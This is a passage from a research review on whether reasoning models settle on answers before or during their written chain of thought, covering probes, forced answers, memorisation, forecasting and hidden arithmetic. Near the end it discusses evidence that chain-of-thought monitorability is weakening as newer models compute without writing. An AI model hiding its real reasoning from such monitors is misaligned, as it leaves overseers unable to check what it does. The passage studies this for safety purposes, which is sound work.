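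### More reasoning makes success harder to predict

The most direct evidence about reasoning models comes from Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues' *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). They ran GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort, sampled five answers to each problem, and counted it as solved if the most common answer was right. To predict success, they used probes on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, and compared these with a text baseline that used only the frequencies of words in the problem.

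| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUC, linear probe | AUC, neural-network probe | AUC, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would solve. One would expect this if more of the outcome depends on what happens during the chain of thought. The neural network's predictions improved again at high effort, which suggests that some of the information may still be there in a less accessible form.

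The averages are fragile, however, because they give equal weight to three benchmarks, and one of these, the 2025 AIME, has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of those at high effort, so a third of the final AUC depends on how the probe ranked the two problems the model failed.

A separate test on 2,975 problems from school competitions gives firmer evidence. The correlation between the probes' predicted success rates and the actual rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. For predictions based on word frequencies, it fell from 0.42 to 0.25. One reason may be that success rates vary little when a model solves nearly everything. At high effort, the probes could still predict how hard human students found the problems, with a correlation of 0.83, even though that difficulty had become a poor guide to the model's own failures. On programming tasks, the linear probe's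 AUC barely changed with effort (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

### Deciding whether to reason

A system that could predict success before reasoning could skip reasoning where it isn't needed. The decision depends on how much the expected chance of success with reasoning exceeds the model's confidence in its current answer. If that confidence is 0.2, the model should reason if doing so would raise its chance of success to 0.9, but not if the chance would stay at 0.2.

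In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan and colleagues tested seven rules for deciding, before a chain of thought begins, whether to skip it. Most of the rules were designed for stopping partway through. Four rely on prompts. In three of these, the model is asked whether it has enough information to stop, whether the question needs reasoning, or how confident it is, and the fourth checks whether its forced answers agree. The other three rules use a probe, the average token probability of a forced answer, or the entropy of that answer. The tests used distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500, the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond.

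The rule based on whether there is enough information to stop never skipped reasoning. Using stated confidence to decide when to skip was hardly better than skipping at random. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the stated-confidence rule skipped reasoning on 77% of MATH-500 problems, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.6%. Skipping the same share at random would have given about 81.5%. On GPQA Diamond, the rule's accuracy was 29.3%, compared with about 32.1% for random skipping.

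Rules based on internal information did better but saved few tokens. The rule using token probabilities kept the same model's accuracy within half a percentage point on all four benchmarks while saving 2% to 13% of tokens. Even these figures are optimistic, because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for the internal rules by hand after seeing the results. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the choice between thinking and no-think modes made little difference on most benchmarks, because the model often reasoned at length even in no-think mode.

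The ranking and calibration scores were unstable too. The probe's AUC of 0.722 for the smallest model on the AIME appears to come from three correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The probe would then have ranked 26 of the 36 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer correctly. On GPQA Diamond, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.53. The model was right only 19% of the time without reasoning, so most of this error must have been overconfidence.

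The choice is harder at step zero than partway through because less information is available. Partway through, a rule can use intermediate results and check whether successive forced answers agree, and it can be applied again later if reasoning continues. At step zero, Tan and colleagues had to replace the reasoning with a stock phrase that contains no information about the question, and they could apply each rule only once. The confidence scores also concerned the answer without reasoning, so they didn't measure how much reasoning would help.

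Lugoloobi and colleagues come closer to measuring that benefit, because they trained a separate probe for each option. Their system chose among two smaller models and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B by picking the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose low effort has p = 0.85 and c = 0.1, and high effort has p = 0.92 and c = 1. With λ = 0.05 the values are 0.845 and 0.87, so the system chooses high effort. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.84 and 0.82, and it chooses low effort.

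On MATH, a large set of competition-style problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of always using high effort at about 70% lower cost, and on the 2025 AIME it matched the best accuracy at 37% lower cost. Similar savings are sometimes possible without a forecast for each question. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model scored 94.5% at a cost of $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 94.4% at $2.40, so always using the small model would have worked just as well.

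## Memorised questions, general knowledge or unwritten computation

A forced answer or a probe can show that a model favours an answer at step zero, but not where the preference came from. Yong and colleagues suggested that it comes from exposure during training, but did not test this. If models favour answers early only because they have memorised the test questions, the early preference should mostly disappear on new ones. If models work out answers while reading the question, the preference should appear on new questions too, and should grow as models become more capable.

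### Four possible sources

A model may favour an answer before it starts reasoning because its training data contained the test question and its answer, a problem called contamination, and it memorised the pair. It may also have learned the relevant fact from ordinary text, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It may compute the answer while reading the question, by combining facts or doing arithmetic in its hidden states. Or it may favour a certain option letter, or an option that looks like a right answer, largely regardless of the question.

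To tell general knowledge from a memorised question, researchers can change the question and test whether the model still favours the right answer before it reasons. A model that has learned a fact should do so however the question is worded, and on other questions that need the same fact. Memorising one test question gives no such advantage on other wordings or questions. Asking whether the preference came from training doesn't help, because general knowledge comes from training too.

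| Source of the preference | Reworded question | New question of the same kind | Options in a new order | Question that needs more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised question | Weakens | Disappears | Survives only if the model memorised the option's content | Disappears |
| Known fact | Survives | Survives if the model knows the new fact | Survives | Weakens unless the model can combine facts |
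| Computation while reading | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weakens as steps increase |
| Letter or other cue | Survives | Survives | Follows the letter or cue | Survives |

A model can draw on several of these sources to answer one question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas before writing anything, for example, it must know two facts and combine them. Some evidence also fits several sources equally well. Larger models memorise more text, know more facts and can compute more while reading, so any of the three could explain why they reach their MMLU answers earlier than smaller models.

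### Option letters and other cues

Letter preferences are the easiest source to measure, because they show up even when there is no question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues studied these preferences in Llama 3.1 8B in *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (August 2024), before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. They gave the model a prompt with "QUESTION" in place of the question and "CHOICE" in place of each option. They then averaged each letter's probability over every order of the four letters to get its base rate.

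They then used real MMLU questions. For each option, they asked the model whether that option was the most correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Without reasoning, the model strongly favoured C and avoided D. After up to 100 tokens of reasoning, it chose C almost every time and never chose D, although each letter is correct about equally often.

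Base rates accounted for 68% of the variation in how often the model chose each letter when it answered without reasoning, and 93% when it reasoned first. Moore and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which the model settles on an option early and the reasoning reinforces it.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation was negative, so the model chose letters with higher base rates less often. A simple letter preference would produce the opposite, and Moore and colleagues don't explain the result. With only four letters, a strong correlation can also easily arise by chance. Four unrelated points would give one that explains at least 68% of the variation about 18% of the time, and one that explains at least 93% about 4% of the time. Repeating the calculation for MMLU's 57 subjects adds little, because the base rates stay the same and the model tends to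 favour the same letters. The 100-token limit would also often have cut the reasoning off before it reached a conclusion.

The lopsided choices are harder to dismiss. A model that picks C almost regardless of the question has an early preference that isn't based on knowledge of the subject.

A pure bias towards one answer letter would create a large gap between right and wrong answers in early confidence in the correct option, but no gap in entropy. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each on every question, and always answers C. Its confidence in the correct option is 0.7 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, but its entropy is 1.36 bits in both cases. Yong and colleagues found a gap in both measures, so letter bias can't fully explain their curves.

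Shuffling the options, as Cox and colleagues did, removes most of this problem, but it doesn't remove cues in the options themselves, such as one being longer or more carefully qualified than the rest. Researchers can test for these cues by showing the model the options without the question. If its confidence in the correct option averages 0.40 when there are four options, the baseline for that test is 0.40 rather than 0.25. The higher baseline may come from these cues, or the model may have memorised the test question and recognised it from the options alone.

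### Memorised answers

A model that had memorised a question and its official answer would favour the correct option. But models also favour wrong answers early, as Cox and colleagues' probe showed on Anachronisms. Memorisation could explain those preferences only if the training data contained the wrong answers. It could still explain the early preferences on questions the models got right.

The AIME allows a different check because its answers are numerical and hard to guess. The 2024 problems and answers had been online for about a year when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came out. Yet when Dang and colleagues forced answers at step zero, the models' most common answers were almost all wrong. If the models had memorised the correct answers in a form they could use at that point, they would have given them.

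The 2024 AIME may still have been in the models' training data. A model may have memorised a worked solution that it can reproduce only by writing it out line by line. Contamination would then raise its accuracy after reasoning without creating any early preference.

MMLU results are harder to interpret because the benchmark has been public since 2020, before any reasoning model appeared, and its questions offer only four options. When a probe can predict DeepSeek-R1's answer to an MMLU question as soon as the prompt ends, the model may have memorised the question or may know the subject. Either would produce the steady confidence that Goodfire found and make the written reasoning look unnecessary.

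### Forecasting events after training

Questions about the future avoid this difficulty, because a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that had not happened when its training ended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn news articles into forecasting questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. One question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Their system retrieves news articles published at least a month before the outcome to help a model answer.

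The test questions from Chandak and colleagues have outcomes between May and August 2025. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in April 2025, so their knowledge cutoff must be earlier than any of these outcomes. Qwen3 has no official cutoff date. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for one, the answers varied but were most often October 2023 or June 2024.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a forecasting model, to answer these questions. The smaller model in the same family is Qwen3-8B trained further by reinforcement learning on questions from the same collection, whose outcomes came no later than April 2025. The paper describes the larger model only as a member of that family, so the April 2025 limit is certain for the smaller model and very likely right for the larger one. The researchers also used two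 sets of questions from Al Jazeera about later events.

They sampled ten answers with reasoning and ten without for each question, and asked the model to state its confidence each time.

| Period of the events | Forced answer matched the usual answer after reasoning | Rank correlation between stated confidence with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
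| Early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

These questions have no list of options, so few answers would match by chance. The model's answers after reasoning vary from one run to the next, which limits the possible agreement. In the 8-billion-parameter model, even at the lowest temperature tested, only 66% of responses gave the most common answer to their question. Some of the mismatches in the table must therefore come from random variation, so the reasoning may have changed fewer answers than the table suggests.

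Reasoning raised accuracy on the first set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model ended up with the right answer 4% of the time and with the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues also computed the entropy of the forced answer, using the eight most probable answers with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. They sorted the 302 questions in the first set into thirds.

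| Entropy at step zero | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

The gains in this table average 3.3 points, which doesn't quite match the overall gain of 1.9, but both are small. The broader pattern matches what Yong and colleagues saw on exam questions. Here the model cannot have memorised the outcomes, so low entropy can accompany success even without contamination.

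### What a forecast draws on

A model can't have memorised the outcome of a forecasting question, but it can still use general knowledge and the retrieved articles. Two sample questions came without any articles and concern events after training, but much older general knowledge helps to answer both. The first is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. The answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court, where British terrorism cases usually begin. The second is which stadium will host the second leg of an August 2025 football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Each club hosts one match, so a model that knows their home grounds has only two candidates.

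The articles also affect accuracy. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article mentioned the eventual answer, and on 26% to 33% when none did. Part of this difference may arise because events that newspapers can anticipate are also easier to predict.

The articles can't account for most of the confident, correct forecasts. In the third of questions with the lowest entropy, the prompt contained the answer 16% of the time, but the forced answers were right 54% of the time. So at least 38 of those 54 percentage points came from questions where the articles didn't name the answer. The model must have inferred those answers or known enough to make a good guess.

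Sarfati and colleagues tested the influence of the articles more directly in the smaller model by removing one at a time. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. They averaged only three responses per prompt, so some of these shifts would have happened even with no article removed. In 107 of the 460, the reasoning text changed no more than it normally does between runs. An article can therefore affect a forecast without visibly changing the reasoning, as one would expect if the model uses the article mainly while reading the prompt.

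The researchers used the forced answers to save tokens. They trained a classifier on the entropy, the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second most likely answer and the number of different answers. When the classifier's score was high enough, the model answered immediately. This saved 30% to 47% of tokens and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning.

That saving is useful, but accuracy is a weak test of the classifier on this task. Reasoning raises accuracy by about two points overall, so skipping it on a random 40% of questions would lower accuracy by less than one point. On mathematics problems, where reasoning can add 60 points or more, the same classifier's mistakes could lower accuracy far more.

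### Arithmetic that a model cannot look up

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, removed general knowledge from the problem almost entirely. They gave models small sets of equations with random letters and digits, such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

A model must work out that B is 5 before it can find A. Three worked examples in the prompt showed each step in writing, and the nine models, none of which was a reasoning model, solved nearly all the problems this way.

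The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position to predict the variable's value. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000. No sum appeared in both groups, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 goes with 5. The table gives the best accuracy at any position before and during the reasoning, for the values that Qwen2.5-7B needed to solve the problems.

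| Calculations needed to find the value | Best accuracy before reasoning | Best accuracy during reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the question states it) | 100% | 100% |
| One | 36% to 51% | 100% |
| Two | 17% to 23% | 95% to 100% |
| Three | 18% | 100% |

Before the reasoning began, the probes could partly read the result of one calculation, but hardly anything beyond that. In the example above, accuracy for B before reasoning ranged from 29% in Mistral-Nemo to 67% in Qwen2.5-32B. For A, the best accuracy was 17.8% or 17.9% in six of the nine models. The probes for those six had probably found no signal and always predicted the most common digit, since such different models would otherwise be unlikely to agree so closely. These models therefore seem able to do a calculation while reading, but only a very short one.

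Probe accuracy before reasoning is surprisingly low even for a single calculation. These models can all add 2 and 3 immediately when asked, but the worked examples showed the sum written out later, so the model did not need the result while reading the question. It may have delayed a calculation it could have done at once. The value could also be present in a form that a linear probe misses.

One set of problems included an extra equation that was irrelevant to the answer. Before the model started reasoning, the probes could read the value from this equation with 44% accuracy, about as well as B (48%), which the model did need. Once the reasoning started, the best accuracy fell to 24% for the irrelevant value and rose to 100% for B. The model seems to compute roughly and unselectively while reading the problem, and its reasoning then concentrates on what the answer requires.

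Kudo and colleagues also swapped hidden states between problems with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. Swapping states in the written reasoning could make the model give the other problem's answer, but swapping them in the question had little effect, including at the equation where the probes had found B. They conclude that the chain of thought faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer.

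This conclusion holds for these problems but is narrower than it seems, because the written text stayed in place during the swaps. When the model gave its answer, the text already contained "A = 1 + 5", and the model only had to finish that sum. The experiment shows that a model uses its latest written step when it has one. Because the model had hardly any early preference in these problems, the experiment can't establish what it would do if such a preference conflicted with the text.

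The contrast between Anachronisms and the arithmetic problems fits the distinction between knowledge and computation. Recognising that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima takes knowledge that a model can retrieve while reading. In the arithmetic problems, it can retrieve only single-digit sums, and the early signal almost vanishes after one of them. Kudo and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their results differ from those of Cox and colleagues.

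### Knowing the facts without being able to combine them

A model may know every fact needed to answer a question and still have no early preference for the answer. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, showed this in small 12-layer models that they trained from scratch on data about an invented world. Because they wrote all the training data, they knew which facts and questions each model had seen.

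The world had 1,000 entities, linked by relations like those between a person, an employer and a city. Every model learned all the individual facts. It was also trained on questions that combine facts, such as which city a person's employer is based in, but only for 900 of the entities. The researchers then tested whether it could combine facts about the other 100. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write out the steps first.

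| Task | Entities practised in combined questions, answer only | New entities, answer only | New entities, steps written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow two relations in a row | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three by value | 100% | 18% | 92% |

On the first task, the models that gave only an answer were always right about entities they had practised on and never right about others, although they had learned the same kinds of individual facts about both groups. If tested only on the practised questions, they would have seemed able to combine facts in their hidden states, when they had apparently memorised the combinations.

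The failure occurred only on certain tasks. A model can find the tallest of three people by looking up all three heights in parallel, but to find the city of someone's employer, it must identify the employer before it can look up the city. Writing out the employer's name gives the model a fresh pass through all its layers for the second lookup.

Larger models trained on ordinary text do better than this, and in the questions about state capitals, Gemma could combine two facts without writing out any steps. But the small models' results show that a model can be highly accurate on familiar questions and still fail completely on new ones that need exactly the same facts and steps. Pengmei and colleagues also found that, early in training, the models that wrote out their steps often gave right answers even when steps were missing or wrong. With further training, the steps came to match the answers.

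### What the newest models can solve without writing

The models in the arithmetic experiments are now old and small, and newer models can do much more computation without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this ability in new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which indicate that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

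The institute measures unwritten computation with mathematics problems, graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model tested earlier had reached about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model may solve a problem very differently from a student.

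These figures come from models that had to answer at once, and a model may compute less before it starts reasoning in an ordinary run. In the arithmetic experiments, models that could add single digits instantly often hadn't done so before their reasoning began. The 40-minute figure is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the early preferences that unwritten computation could produce in GPT-6 Astra than as a measurement of them.

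A correct answer without written reasoning doesn't prove that the model computed it either, because the model may have memorised it. A model may immediately answer a problem that takes a student 40 minutes if the problem is in its training data.

OpenAI's finding that models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought has the same ambiguity. The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token:

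perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. A model can lower its perplexity by learning more facts, by memorising more passages word for word, or by becoming better at working out what must follow. Any of these could help it answer without writing out its reasoning, so the correlation does not show which is responsible. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the correlation and argues that AI companies should publish both measures for each model.

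Changes to a model's architecture may be more informative. OpenAI found that some of them also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover points to press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design in which the hidden states pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Looping adds steps of computation for each token but no parameters in which to store facts. If looping explains part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement, that part probably comes from computation rather than memory.

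### A test that could separate the sources

Researchers could distinguish memorised questions from the other sources of step-zero confidence by comparing a model trained before a benchmark was published with one trained after. Both would answer the original questions and reworded versions with the same answers. These invented figures show average confidence in the correct option at step zero.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Difference |
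|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Trained after publication | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The newer model is more confident on the original questions by 0.35. It would be a mistake to blame all of this on contamination, because newer models also tend to know more and compute better. On the reworded questions, which neither model has seen, the newer model is still ahead by 0.18. The remaining 0.17 depends on the exact wording:

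(0.80 − 0.60) − (0.45 − 0.42) = 0.17

The older model's difference is subtracted in case rewording made the questions slightly harder. If the early preference came only from contamination, the newer model would lead on the original questions but not on the reworded ones. If contamination played no part, the newer model's lead would be the same on both, and the result would be 0.

Rewording the questions isn't enough to rule out memorisation, because a model may learn the answer itself from a leaked question. If a benchmark asks for an obscure date and the model memorises that date, it will favour the right answer however the question is worded, just as if it had learned the date from an encyclopedia. Dang and colleagues changed a model's reasoning by teaching it plain statements about letter counts in many wordings, which suggests that this kind of transfer happens easily.

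A stricter version changes the question so that the answer changes too. If a printer prints 40 pages a minute, a 600-page book takes 15 minutes and an 800-page book takes 20. A model that had memorised the first problem might still favour 15 at step zero on the second. If the newer model gave 15 a probability of 0.30 on the changed problem and the older model gave it 0.05, memory would be the obvious explanation, since neither knowledge nor correct computation would favour that answer.

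To separate knowledge from computation, researchers could state all the necessary facts in the prompt, using invented names so that the model has nothing to recall, and then vary the number of steps. A preference that came from stored facts would disappear when the names changed, while one that came from computation would remain but weaken as the number of steps grew. Kudo and colleagues already use arithmetic problems of this kind to test models that don't reason at length.

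Comparing models is harder to arrange than comparing questions. Developers often don't say when their training data ends, as with Qwen3, and many benchmark questions come from exams that were online long before the benchmark. For MMLU, the older model would have to predate all reasoning models. It could still be tested, because a forced answer needs no training in reasoning, but the two models would then differ in their training methods as well as in what they had seen. Training two copies of one model, with the test questions in only one copy's data, would avoid this difference in methods.

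The main experiments on early preferences do not include this comparison. Yong and colleagues tested two reasoning models on benchmarks that were already public, and so did the Goodfire researchers in their main experiment. Sarfati and colleagues cover only one of the four cells, original questions given to a model trained before the outcomes occurred. Pengmei and colleagues controlled all of what their models had seen, and their comparison of practised and new combinations is close to a small version of this test. However, they used tiny models and an invented world.
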